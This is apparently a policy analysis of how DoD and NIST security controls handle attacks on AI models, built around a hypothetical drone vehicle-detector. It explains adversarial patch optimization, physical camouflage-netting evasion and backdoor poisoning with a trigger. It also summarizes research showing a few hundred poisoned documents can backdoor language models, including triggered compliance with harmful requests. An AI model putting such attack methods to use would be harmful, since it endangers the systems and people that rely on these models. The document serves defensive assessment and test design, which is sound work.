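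An official who notices the gap has some grounds for refusing to sign. In its 2022 instruction, DoD requires a system's risk rating to reflect the most severe threat to any of its components, so the official shouldn't dismiss a threat to the model just because the model has no ATO of its own. In the guide, DoD also writes that managing cybersecurity risk requires models to be "free of exploitable vulnerabilities", and a model surely has one if a printed pattern reliably makes it mistake trucks for buses. The official could cite either passage and send the package back for an attack test. But the official has to think of doing so, and one who accepts the 94% and signs has not clearly broken any of these rules.

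## What do the control lists written for AI systems add?

DoD's Tailoring Guide ends with lists of suggested controls for AI systems, with 343 entries in total. DoD marks 300 of them as applying to the model itself, but most of those protect the model's files from unauthorized access. On a generous count, 17 concern what the model does with its inputs, and none specifically calls for trying to make the model give a wrong answer.

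### From an overlay to a guide

In 2024 David McKeown, DoD's chief information security officer, told Federal News Network that his team had written an RMF overlay for AI that covered training data, inputs, outputs and models. Overlays normally give detailed instructions, but McKeown said this one was vaguer about what to look for and added that "it's a start". He also thought that many concerns about AI lay outside cybersecurity and needed a broader framework, such as the one NIST had published for managing AI risk.

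The overlay was probably an early form of the Tailoring Guide. DoD issued version 1 of the guide on 2 July 2024 and version 2 on 14 July 2025. According to the revision history, the most significant change in version 2 was a set of controls to consider when assessing models through the Assess Only process. There doesn't seem to be a version 3. The Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software*, approved on 31 August 2026, still cited version 2.

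DoD compiled the lists from interviews with its own experts, an outside catalogue of attacks on AI, and earlier analyses of software security. It calls them "a reasonable starting point" and warns that they aren't a complete analysis of the threats or the defences.

### Threats at four stages

The outside catalogue is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains it. ATLAS lists the goals and techniques of people who attack AI systems, based on real attacks and on demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission.

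DoD divides the life of an AI system into four stages and provides a pair of tables for each. The first table in a pair names threats and gives a general response to them. The second lists controls. The threat tables come to this:

| Stage | Threats named | Examples | General response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and acquisition | 1 | A compromised supplier of data, hardware, software or models | Set standards and find trustworthy sources |
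| Development | 4 | Poisoning; theft of training data to build a substitute model | Secure the training environment and monitor training |
| Deployment and use | 23 | Evasion; extraction; denial of service | Secure the operating environment |
| Monitoring | 3 | Evasion; floods of junk data; running up the owner's computing costs | Monitor well, and protect the monitoring from deception |

The threats are well chosen. In the entry on poisoning, for example, DoD distinguishes between adding bad examples to a dataset, altering examples already in it, and tampering with the learning process. The entry also covers backdoors.

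### Counting the controls

Each list of controls has two columns, one for the infrastructure layer (the host) and one for AI models. DoD puts a mark in one column or both:

| Stage | Host only | Model only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and acquisition | 3 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Development | 18 | 102 | 81 | 201 |
| Deployment and use | 21 | 48 | 53 | 122 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
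| All stages | 43 | 158 | 142 | 343 |

Each control and each enhancement counts as one entry, and counts again for every other stage where it appears. The least certain entries are the four under SI-12, on keeping and disposing of information, which appear at two stages. Moving them from "host only" to the model's total would raise that total from 300 to 308.

The model has many more entries of its own than the host does, but a mark in the model's column often calls for protecting access to the model rather than examining it. For models in use, for example, DoD suggests AC-2(5), which logs people out when they are inactive, and IA-5(1), which governs passwords. Nobody logs in to the drone's vehicle finder, and it has no password, so these controls make sense only for the software and people around the model file.

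Another 34 of the model-only entries at the development stage are the control SA-8 and its 33 enhancements. SA-8 requires engineers to follow sound security principles, and each enhancement names one, such as "Reduced Complexity" or "Secure Defaults". These principles are sensible for the program that loads the drone's model, but it is much harder to see how an engineer would apply them to the model's parameters.

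### Sorting them by what they act on

A program's staff can sort the 300 entries marked for models in two steps. The first is to pull out every control that somebody could plausibly carry out by testing the model, or by watching or filtering its inputs and outputs. There are 12 of these:

- CA-7 and CA-7(4), continuous monitoring
- CA-8, penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system
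- CM-3(2) and CM-4(1), testing changes before they go into use
- SA-11 and SA-11(2), testing and threat analysis by the developer
- SI-4 and SI-4(12), system monitoring and automatic alerts
- SI-10 and SI-10(3), checking inputs
- SI-15, filtering outputs

The second step is to sort everything else by the letters at the start of its number:

- **People and access:** AC (access control), AT (staff training), IA (identification), PE (physical protection) and PS (personnel).
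- **Files, software and configuration:** AU (logs), CM (configuration), CP (backups and contingency plans), MA (maintenance), MP (storage media), SC (communications) and SI (integrity).
- **Suppliers and developers:** SA (acquisition) and SR (supply chain), plus RA-3(1), which concerns supply chain risk.
- **Plans, privacy and incidents:** CA (assessment), IR (incident response), PL and PM (planning and management), PT (personal information) and the rest of RA (risk assessment).

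The result looks like this:

| What the control acts on | Design and acquisition | Development | Deployment and use | Monitoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and access | 0 | 31 | 39 | 0 | 70 |
| Files, software and configuration | 0 | 86 | 46 | 0 | 132 |
| Suppliers and developers | 9 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 52 |
| Plans, privacy and incidents | 3 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 29 |
| The model's behaviour | 0 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
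| Total | 12 | 183 | 101 | 4 | 300 |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, PE-10, an emergency power switch, relates only loosely to people and access. But moving entries among the first four rows doesn't change the last row, which is the one that matters here.

The count of 17 is also generous. SI-4 mainly covers spotting intruders, and CA-7 mainly covers tracking whether the other controls still work. They are in the last row because DoD expects monitoring of AI systems to detect "deviations from expected, trained behavior". A stricter count would leave out the four monitoring controls and come to 9 entries out of 300.

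CA-8 and SA-11 look the most promising, since both involve testing. But a penetration tester normally tries to get into a computer, and DoD doesn't explain in the guide what the tester should do to a model. For the drone, a tester could satisfy a loosely worded CA-8 by attacking the ground server's login page, or by printing patterned netting and photographing trucks under it. The security plan would list either test under the same control number.

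### One answer to 23 threats

The mismatch between threats and controls is easiest to see at the deployment stage. The 23 threats in the guide's Table 3-1 include evasion, extraction and inversion (working backwards from a model's answers to its training data), as well as the steps an attacker might take beforehand. An enemy who had recovered one of the drones could follow the list almost in order, by getting full access to the model, finding out which labels it can produce, copying it, testing the netting on the copy, and then using the netting on real trucks.

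DoD gives the same response to all 23. Organizations must secure the environment where the system operates, using configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. DoD claims this protects against attempts to duplicate, degrade or alter the AI system.

It does help with many of the 23. Encryption may keep the enemy laboratory from reading the model off the captured drone's storage, and identification limits who can send queries to a model on a server. Contingency plans help when someone knocks a service offline.

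But the first five measures don't address the netting. The model can still label a fuel truck a bus when the drone's settings are correct, the operator is properly logged in, the video is encrypted, a backup is in place and last week's scan was clean. Only monitoring might reveal the error, and somebody would have to know what to watch for.

DoD lists evasion again at the monitoring stage, which has only five controls: two kinds of continuous monitoring, trend analysis, incident monitoring and vulnerability scanning. An authorizing official may accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system at all if someone documents the reasons in the POA&M and obtains an exception to policy. DoD also leaves others to set standards for how often to check a model's performance and how far that performance may fall.

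The two testing controls, CA-8 and SA-11, are on the development list but not the deployment list. Testing early makes sense because the contractor can still retrain the model. But a team that looked up evasion in the deployment table and then checked the matching controls would find neither.

DoD comes close to asking for an attack test in one sentence of the guide. In the discussion of suppliers, it writes that trust in the supply chain can deal with most of the threats, but that testing in a realistic "contested" environment, or a simulated one, is needed to make sure. A contested environment includes an opponent, and a tester who thought of it might well have that opponent use netting. But DoD doesn't connect this sentence to any control. Assessors check the controls in the security plan, so a program that worked only from the lists could easily miss the sentence.

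### Does anyone have to use the lists?

DoD doesn't require most systems to apply the entries in its guide. It calls them "things that can be applied to AI" and leaves stakeholders to choose the ones that are appropriate and feasible. DoD doesn't apply the guide retroactively to systems already in operation, but it asks organizations to use it in their annual reviews of controls.

The drone's owner could therefore add 200 of the suggested entries, or 20, or none. The owner would still have to implement the CNSS baseline, which already contains many of the same controls. But once the authorizing official approves a security plan that includes a suggested control, the owner must implement that control and the assessor must check it.

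Since 8 September 2026, AI tools used for the Department of War's proprietary software development have faced a stricter rule, set out in *Accelerated Mission Software*. A tool's makers must have developed it with the AI cybersecurity requirements "as defined in" the Tailoring Guide, and the department must have explicitly authorized it through its formal cybersecurity approval process. The supplier must also guarantee by contract that it won't share government data or use it to train outside models. MeriTalk reported the same conditions.

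This rule is mostly about coding assistants. If army programmers use one to write the software that displays the drone's video, the rule may well apply to the assistant and make the guide binding for it. The rule doesn't apply to the vehicle finder, which labels targets, because that model isn't a tool for developing software.

It isn't clear what the rule requires, even for coding assistants. The Department of War treats the guide as a source of defined requirements, but DoD wrote it as a list of options. A supplier could say it had considered all 343 entries and chosen 40. The official who reviewed the tool would have to decide whether that was enough.

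Two other parts of the instruction may affect the drone more. Software projects must undergo continuous or periodic adversarial security testing, and the Department of War says the testing will cover automated pipelines, scripts that set up infrastructure, code repositories and running applications. The software that runs the drone's model is presumably a running application, but the list doesn't mention the model itself.

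The Department of War also requires organizations to set measurable performance benchmarks for "each AI-enabled capability", meet them before deployment and keep monitoring them afterwards. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) described this as a duty that covers every such capability. The wording supports that reading, but the requirement appears under a heading about AI in software development, so a program could argue that it doesn't cover a vehicle finder. If the vehicle finder is covered, the army could choose resistance to netting as a benchmark, but the wording would also allow it to choose the 94% detection rate on ordinary pictures.

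### NIST's overlays

NIST is writing its own overlays. In August 2025 it published a concept paper for its project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). In October 2026 it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order of 29 September had told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

The project has five proposed use cases, and NIST (2026) planned to cover them in four overlays, with a separate volume on method. As of 20 October 2026, the project's page offered nothing more advanced than an outline:

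| Planned overlay | Use cases | What NIST had released |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | An annotated outline, January 2026 |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | A description in the concept paper |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers | A description in the concept paper |
| IR 8605D | Single AI agents; groups of AI agents | Descriptions in the concept paper |

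NIST's work on the overlays is running late. It first hoped to issue a public draft in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, NIST moved the date to the third quarter, which ended in June, and promised final versions in 2027 if it had the resources. The overlays will be voluntary, and NIST says organizations can borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like.

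The drone's model belongs under predictive AI, since NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* includes classification services in that category. The fit isn't perfect, because the two business tasks in the NIST outline are predicting when machinery will need maintenance and screening job applicants. NIST also assumes a system with a moderate-impact baseline, whereas the drone's integrity rating is high.

NIST's method is better suited to finding gaps than DoD's. NIST starts from the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, looks for controls that address them, and labels each control with the codes of the relevant attacks. Someone worried about evasion can look up its code and see which controls NIST thinks are useful. Readers can't do this with DoD's single response to 23 threats.

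The outline works through 11 sample controls, of which six are outside the moderate baseline, and names 48 more for possible inclusion. Several of them come closer to an attack test than anything in DoD's lists:

- **SA-15(1), quality metrics.** NIST suggests that metrics can serve as benchmarks for "resilience against known attack types", and doesn't expect an organization to deploy a model that falls short.
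- **SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration.** Tests can include looking for ways that an attacker could feed data to a model in order to draw out more of its training data. How often to run them may depend on how sensitive the data is.
- **SI-4(2), automated monitoring.** Automated tools identify attempts to poison or evade the model and alert the right people.
- **CM-4, impact analysis.** Before a change, the organization considers the effect on the model's behaviour as well as on the software. That would be useful for the drone, which gets a retrained model every month.

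SA-15(1) is the best of these controls because a tester more or less has to carry out an attack and count the failures to find out whether a model meets a benchmark for resilience to it. NIST also names CA-8 and SA-11(5), both forms of penetration testing, but only as candidates, and it has not yet written guidance on applying them to a model.

An overlay can change the requirement in a control, fill in a blank such as how often to do something, or add to the discussion that accompanies the control. NIST changes none of the requirements in the 11 samples. It adds to the discussion for all of them and also fills in a blank for one, RA-5 on scanning. In the SP 800-53 catalogue, the discussion explains a control but doesn't add to what an organization must do, and assessors check the requirement. An organization could therefore adopt SA-15(1), set a metric for ordinary accuracy alone, and pass.

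NIST may fix this in the public draft. It has asked reviewers to identify gaps and is open to adding controls that aren't in the catalogue. In the meantime, the drone's owner can add SA-15(1), which is missing from DoD's lists, during tailoring and specify the metric. The security plan could say, for example, that the contractor will photograph 100 fuel trucks under patterned netting designed to fool the current version of the model, and that the army won't load a version that mislabels more than five.

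## Do any controls test whether the model can be fooled by its inputs?

No control on DoD's lists for AI systems requires anyone to test a model against evasion. Two controls, CA-8 (penetration testing) and SA-11(2) (threat modelling by the developer), have blanks that a system owner could fill in to require such a test. The rest check the form of the input, the form of the output or the software in between, and an image of a truck covered in patterned netting to fool the model can pass all of those checks.

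### How an attacker finds the pattern

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make its error small. An attacker who wants to evade the finished model takes the same measure of error and adjusts the picture to make it large:

δ* = argmax over δ in Δ of loss( f(x + δ; θ), y )

As before, f(x + δ; θ) is the model's answer to the altered picture, y is the correct label, and the attacker does not change the parameters θ. The loss is the penalty for a wrong answer. The change δ lists the amounts to add to the pixels, Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make, and δ* is the most damaging change in that set.

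An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate how the loss responds to each pixel, and so which way to change each one. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, trims the result to keep it within Δ, and repeats. The contractor uses much the same calculus to train the model. The attacker's search may miss the worst δ, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is safe.

A great deal depends on Δ. In a digital attack, the attacker edits the image file, and a common rule is that no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε:

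|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

If ε is 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a person would hardly notice the change. But an enemy would have to alter the drone's images between the camera and the model, and ordinary security controls are good at preventing that.

In a physical attack, the enemy changes the truck. Only the pixels that show the netting can change, the colours have to be ones a printer can produce, and the enemy doesn't know the drone's height or angle in advance. So the attacker looks for a single pattern P that works well on average:

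P* = argmax over P of the average, over x and t, of loss( f(A(x, P, t); θ), y )

A(x, P, t) is the picture x with the pattern P pasted onto the truck after a random transformation t, such as shrinking, turning or darkening the pattern.

Both calculations need θ, so an attacker without it has to query the model or use a substitute model. A test that gives the attacker full knowledge should therefore come closer to the worst case. An enemy could plausibly gain that knowledge by shooting down a drone and taking it apart.

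### Printed patterns on real cars

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked a detector that does a similar job to the drone's. They used YOLOv3, a popular detector from 2018, and tuned it on a collection of more than 25,000 overhead images with labelled cars. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model who wants cars to disappear, as opposed to being mislabelled. For each picture, their program made this quantity as small as possible:

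L(P) = max(S) + a · NPS(P) + b · TV(P)

S is the set of the detector's objectness scores, its confidence that there is an object at each place in the picture, and max(S) is the highest score. NPS(P) penalises colours that printers can't reproduce, and TV(P) penalises abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels. The weights a and b were 0.01 and 2.5. Some smoothing made the pattern much more effective. In one set of trials, the pattern cut the scores by an average of 33% with b at 0, 81% with b at 1 and 47% with b at 40, when it was almost a single colour.

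They tried two main placements: a sheet on the roof, about the size of a large poster, and strips 3.2 metres long on three sides of the car. They first pasted the patterns into aerial pictures of a street and measured mean average precision, a standard score that rewards a detector for finding objects and marks it down for false alarms:

| Pattern | Sheet on the roof | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|
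| None | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Random | 20.0% | 27.3% |
| Optimized | 6.0% | 7.5% |

The optimized roof sheet lowered the detector's precision by 50 points, and a random one lowered it by 36, so most of the drop came from putting any busy pattern on the roof. Woo and Lee, however, attribute the drop mainly to the optimized pattern rather than to covering the car. Their other measure supports this for the roof sheet, since the objectness score fell by an average of 73% with the optimized pattern and 29% with the random one.

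The two measures also give different results on whether training with simulated weather helps. Some of the patterns were trained with simulated rain, fog and snow, and Woo and Lee conclude that this didn't help, because those patterns lowered the scores less than the others did. But the same patterns lowered precision more than the others in all six comparisons. Anyone planning such a test needs to decide beforehand what counts as a failure.

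For the outdoor trials, the patterns were printed on coated paper and placed on or around three cars. The cameras were about 40 metres up beside a street and on a drone about 60 metres above a car park. On the street, the roof sheet reduced the average objectness score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. The strips reduced it only to 43% in one trial and 75% in another, although they had lowered the scores most in the simulation. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips' effect depends on their exact position relative to the car, whereas a roof sheet moves with the car. In the car park, the roof sheet reduced the score to between 21% and 75% of its normal value.

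These results make the netting plausible, but they don't show how often it would work. The outdoor trials used three cars and produced 7,351 frames. At the cameras' rate of 25 frames a second, that is about five minutes of video if the researchers kept every frame. The table of outdoor results also credits a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the data may be older than the rest of the study. A lower score also doesn't always mean that the detector missed the car. If a car's score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, a detector that reports everything above 0.5 will miss it, but one that reports everything above 0.2 will still find it.

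### The state of the defences

One common defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training procedure:

θ* = argmin over θ of Σ max over δ in Δ of loss( f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ )

For every training picture, the program finds a damaging change and then adjusts the parameters to cope with it. This helps mostly against the kinds of change in Δ, so the contractor could train the drone's model on tiny pixel changes and leave it nearly as weak against netting as before. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers mainly on how well they handle small digital changes, so a high rank is weak evidence that a classifier can withstand a printed pattern on a truck. Woo and Lee recommend including realistic patches in both the training and the tests.

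Other defences look for the patch itself. Woo and Lee cite a 2024 method by Jing and colleagues that finds and removes patches without prior knowledge of the attack. They also cite a 2025 benchmark in which Zheng and colleagues found that a defence's accuracy at locating a patch may not show whether it protects the detector. Even if the drone has a patch remover, an assessor still needs to know how many trucks the whole system finds.

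### Controls on inputs, outputs and software

SI-10, information input validation, seems like the natural control for dealing with a misleading picture. It requires the owner to name certain inputs and check that they are valid. STIGViewer's *Information Input Validation* reproduces the example of a field that accepts numbers from 1 to 100, so the system should refuse "387" and "abc". SI-10 is in the moderate and high baselines, so it is in the drone owner's starting set of controls.

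A picture of a truck under netting is valid in this sense. It has the right dimensions and format, every pixel value is within the permitted range, and it shows what was in front of the camera. The owner could define validity more strictly, for example by making the software reject any frame that appears to contain an adversarial pattern. SI-10 permits that, but an assessor has no reason to expect it. Even with such a filter, testers would still have to attack the model and the filter together, because an enemy could design netting that gets past both.

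The enhancement SI-10(3) covers how a system responds to invalid inputs. myctrl.tools' *SI-10(3) Predictable Behavior* explains that the system should move to a known state without harmful side effects. DISA, the department's information technology agency, has a matching checklist item for assessors, reproduced in Tenable's *CCI-002754*, which adds that the behaviour should reflect the organization's objectives. The rules under *SRG-APP-000447*, part of DoD's security requirements guides, apply similar wording to container platforms and domain name servers. None of this applies to the netting, because the picture is a valid input, and a model that misses the same truck every time may still be behaving predictably.

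SI-15, output filtering, calls for checking that a program's output matches the expected content. The drone's software could confirm that every label is "truck", "bus" or "armoured vehicle", but a fuel truck labelled "bus" would pass, and if the model missed the truck altogether, there would be no output to check. A more elaborate filter, of the kind Woo and Lee suggest, could flag a vehicle whose label changes from one frame to the next. This would help against a pattern that fools the model only from some angles, but not against one that fools it throughout the pass.

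SI-4, system monitoring, is mainly about detecting attacks on the system and unauthorized connections to it, but an enemy can drape a net over a truck without connecting to the system. CA-7, continuous monitoring, has more potential because the owner must choose "system-level metrics" to track. For example, an analyst could check a sample of the drone's video every day and record how many vehicles the model missed. If it normally misses about five out of 50 and today it missed 35, something is wrong. A person can still see the trucks under the netting, so this comparison would expose the attack, though only after the enemy had used it. Counting only the model's detections wouldn't be enough, since a drop might just mean that the enemy had moved the trucks.

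RA-5 requires the owner to scan for vulnerabilities in the system and its hosted applications. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* calls for scanning tools that use standard ways of listing "platforms, software flaws, and improper configurations", and a weakness that a model learned in training is none of these. The discussion of the control adds that custom software may need further kinds of analysis, but the examples are all ways of analysing code. It also mentions paying outside researchers to report flaws, an offer that an organization can limit to a selected group. The army could invite vetted researchers to attack the drone's model under such a scheme, but RA-5 doesn't require it to.

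### Two controls with useful blanks

NIST's SA-11(2) requires the developer to carry out threat modelling and vulnerability analysis during both development and later testing. The organization must specify the context (including "known or assumed threats"), the tools and methods, the breadth and depth of the work, and the acceptance criteria for the evidence.

If the drone's owner names enemy camouflage as an assumed threat and a maximum miss rate as an acceptance criterion, the contractor will more or less have to run an attack test. If the owner names only intruders and malicious software, the contractor can produce a thorough threat model without mentioning the camouflage netting. An assessor would compare the contractor's work with what the owner wrote. If the owner hasn't specified a test, the contractor could cover the netting with just a paragraph of analysis.

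CA-8 requires penetration testing, and the organization chooses how often to test and which systems or components to cover. Much of NIST's discussion of the control fits attacks on a model well. Testers try to duplicate what adversaries do, within limits on time, resources and skills. The standard method begins with an analysis based on full knowledge of the system, which is what a white-box attacker has. NIST also considers penetration testing especially important when an organization is moving to a newer technology.

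But NIST describes the testers as experts in network, operating system or application security. A team with those skills would probably attack the drone's ground server and radio link, and might not know how to compute a netting pattern that fools the model.

The enhancement CA-8(2), red team exercises, is a better fit. NIST says these exercises simulate attempts to compromise an organization's missions as well as its systems, and that they can reflect real-world conditions better than laboratory tests. Hiding trucks from a surveillance drone compromises the drone's mission. However, the organization decides which exercises to run, and CA-8(2) isn't on any of DoD's lists for AI systems.

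DoD lists SI-10, which covers input checks, only for deployment, and CA-8, which could test whether those checks are enough, only for development. A team that works from one list at a time will never see the two controls together. This gap matters for the drone because its model changes every month after the aircraft enter service.

### Seven satisfied controls and 700 missed vehicles

Suppose version 7 of the drone's model is ready, and the assessor has this evidence:

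| Control | Evidence in the drone's package |
|---|---|
| SI-10 | The software rejected all 500 test frames that had the wrong size or format |
| SI-10(3) | After each bad frame, it logged an error and went on to the next frame |
| SI-15 | Every output was one of the three permitted labels, with a position inside the picture |
| SI-4 | The monitoring tools raised an alarm when a tester plugged in an unknown laptop |
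| RA-5 | The latest scan found no high or critical flaws |
| SA-11(2) | The contractor analysed intrusion, radio jamming and tampering with training images |
| CA-8 | Penetration testers attacked the ground server for a week and didn't get in |

The assessor marks all seven "satisfied", and rightly so, since each piece of evidence meets the control as the owner wrote it.

A separate team now films 1,000 different vehicles from the drone under three conditions. The model finds 900 of them without netting, a little worse than the contractor's 94%, as one might expect on unfamiliar ground:

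| Condition | Found | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No netting | 900 | 100 | 10% | 8% to 12% |
| Netting with a random pattern | 850 | 150 | 15% | 13% to 17% |
| Netting with a pattern computed for version 7 | 300 | 700 | 70% | 67% to 73% |

The intervals show how far chance might have moved each result. For a miss rate p in n independent trials, a simple version is:

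p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.7 and n = 1,000, this gives 0.7 ± 0.028. The random netting is a control, like the random patches in Woo and Lee's study. It shows that covering the vehicles accounts for only 5 of the 60 extra points, so the computed pattern accounts for the other 55.

The tester could also reasonably count only the 900 vehicles that the model would have found without the pattern, leaving out the 100 it would have missed anyway. If the 300 vehicles that the model still found were all among those 900, the attack succeeded on 600 of 900, or 67%. Both figures are correct, but a report that doesn't say which one it gives can confuse readers.

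The official also needs to know what kind of attacker the test assumed. For this one, the report might state:

- **Goal:** make the model miss the vehicle throughout a ten-second pass.
- **Knowledge:** the parameters of version 7, read from a captured aircraft, but none of the training images.
- **Means:** netting in ordinary printing colours over the roof and sides, and no access to the army's computers.
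- **Effort:** two engineers working for three weeks with one workstation.
- **Conditions:** dry weather and daylight, with the drone at 60 to 120 metres.

The assumption of modest equipment is realistic, since Woo and Lee ran all their experiments on one workstation with a consumer graphics card. The official needs these assumptions to judge whether the likely enemy could do the same, because the 70% alone doesn't show how much skill or equipment an attacker would need.

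The interval would be too narrow if the trials weren't independent. Suppose the team had 20 trucks and photographed each one 50 times. Pictures of the same truck tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.5, or 25.5. The 1,000 pictures then provide about as much information as 39 independent ones, and the interval widens to 56% to 84%. The team would do better to photograph more trucks than to take more pictures of each.

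Even a good interval describes only the pattern that the team tried. A more skilful attacker might find one that hides 900 vehicles, so the measured failure rate is closer to a minimum than a maximum. Testers also cannot solve this problem by trying everything. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives sensitivity to small changes in input as one reason why traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

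### Do CA-8 and RA-5 already cover this?

A defender of the present controls could argue that the catalogue already provides for attack tests, and that the only problem is that owners and assessors read it too narrowly. Penetration testing under CA-8 looks for "vulnerabilities that could be exploited by adversaries" in a system or its components. The drone's model is a component, and an enemy could exploit its weakness to netting. RA-5 covers hosted applications, and the model is arguably part of one.

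The existing controls do allow a test that attacks the model. A system owner can run one without waiting for a new control, and an authorizing official has grounds to ask for one under CA-8. But CA-8 doesn't ensure that anyone runs such a test, because an attack on the ground server alone also satisfies it.

RA-5 is more useful after the test than before it. It requires the owner to fix genuine vulnerabilities within a set time, and NIST suggests using the results of red team exercises to decide what to scan for. If the owner records the netting result as a vulnerability, the contractor has a deadline to deal with it.

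To turn CA-8 into an attack test, the drone's security plan would have to specify at least the following:

| What to specify | Example for the drone |
|---|---|
| Component | The current version of the vehicle finder, together with any filters around it |
| Frequency | Before any new version goes onto an aircraft |
| Testers | A team independent of the contractor, with at least one person who has attacked image models before |
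| Attacker | Full knowledge of the parameters; control of the vehicle's appearance but not of the video |
| Comparison | The same vehicles with no netting and with random netting |
| Measure | The share of vehicles that the model misses or mislabels, with an interval |
| Limit | The highest failure rate the official will accept, and what happens if a version exceeds it |

Only the first two rows fill blanks in the control. Another enhancement, CA-8(1), could cover the testers' independence, and the remaining rows could go into the rules of engagement that NIST expects all parties to agree on before a test. The owner could also write the attacker and the limit into SA-11(2), so the contractor looks for the weakness before the independent team does.

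Suppose the plan allows five failures among 100 trucks, and a version fails on exactly five. Its true failure rate against that pattern could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. If the official can't tolerate more than 5%, the team needs more trucks or a stricter pass mark.

Frequency is the hardest requirement to meet, because filming hundreds of trucks under netting every month would take up much of the program's time. The team could reasonably compromise by running a digital version of the attack on every retrained model, with the pattern pasted into stored video, and repeating the outdoor test once or twice a year and after any major change. The team should compute a new pattern for each version, since netting designed for version 7 may not work on version 8 even if version 8 is just as easy to fool. The digital test can't replace the outdoor one, because strips in Woo and Lee's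 study were the best placement in simulation but the worse of two tested on the street.

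## Do any controls detect corrupted training data or a planted backdoor?

DoD's suggested controls for AI systems make it harder to get bad data into a model, but none of them requires anyone to look for a backdoor in the finished model. They limit who can access the training images, record where the images came from and detect later changes to the model's file. A program can satisfy all of them even if its model has a backdoor that makes it mislabel every truck with a certain mark on its roof.

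### From wrong labels to a trigger

The crudest way to poison the drone's model is to change labels at random. If someone mislabelled 6,000 of the 60,000 training pictures, the model would probably get worse at recognizing ordinary vehicles, and the contractor would see lower test scores.

A backdoor need not lower those scores. Say the attacker chooses a white ring on the roof as the trigger, adds the ring to 300 pictures of trucks and labels them all "bus". Training then makes the error small over both groups of pictures at once:

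θ* = argmin over θ of [ Σ loss( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ ) + Σ loss( f(T(xⱼ); θ), "bus" ) ]

The first sum covers the 59,700 clean pictures and the second covers the 300 poisoned ones. T(x) is the picture x with a ring added. The clean pictures contain no rings, so the two sums hardly conflict and training can make both small. The model learns what a truck looks like, and also that a ring on the roof means "bus".

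### Why the model passes its accuracy test

Contractors often test a model on pictures set aside from the same collection as its training pictures. If 0.5% of the drone's collection is poisoned, a test set of 1,000 pictures will include about five trucks with rings, all labelled "bus". The model also labels them "bus", which the test counts as correct, so the backdoor slightly improves the score.

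To expose the backdoor, a tester needs correct labels and the right trigger. With both, the results might look like this:

| Test pictures | Number | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vehicles | 1,000 | 940 |
| Trucks with a white cross on the roof | 200 | 186 |
| Trucks with a white ring on the roof | 200 | 8 |

A tester who suspected roof markings but tried only a cross would miss a backdoor triggered by a different marking. Testing every possible marking is impractical, since even one made of just 100 black or white squares has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰.

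### How few examples a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a large training set prevents a few bad examples from affecting a language model. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

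With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100, the attack didn't work. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but the attack still worked on them, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger, and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the total. The model also kept refusing harmful requests that contained a phrase similar to the trigger, much like the drone's model with the white cross.

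These results don't show that 250 pictures would be enough to poison the drone's model. The smallest model in the study had 30 times as many parameters as the drone's, and all the models studied processed text. Souly and colleagues planted fairly simple behaviours, and didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a language model into a product. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

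The study is still a good reason not to judge poisoning by the share of training data that is poisoned. A contractor who expands the drone's training set from 60,000 to 120,000 pictures halves that share but may not weaken the backdoor much. Monthly retraining wouldn't provide the clean training that weakened the backdoor in the study, because the 300 poisoned pictures would still be in the set.

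### Poisoning without access to the training environment

The entry on poisoning in DoD's Tailoring Guide begins with an attacker who "gains access to training environment", so the guide's response is mainly to secure that environment.

But an attacker can poison the drone's model without ever logging in to the contractor's server:

- **The open web.** The contractor might download public aerial photographs to cover more kinds of terrain, including some that the attacker published with false captions. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia.
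- **Purchased imagery.** A dishonest employee at a labelling company can add the 300 pictures before delivery. Souly and colleagues consider infiltration of this kind possible, but note that researchers have studied its feasibility less.
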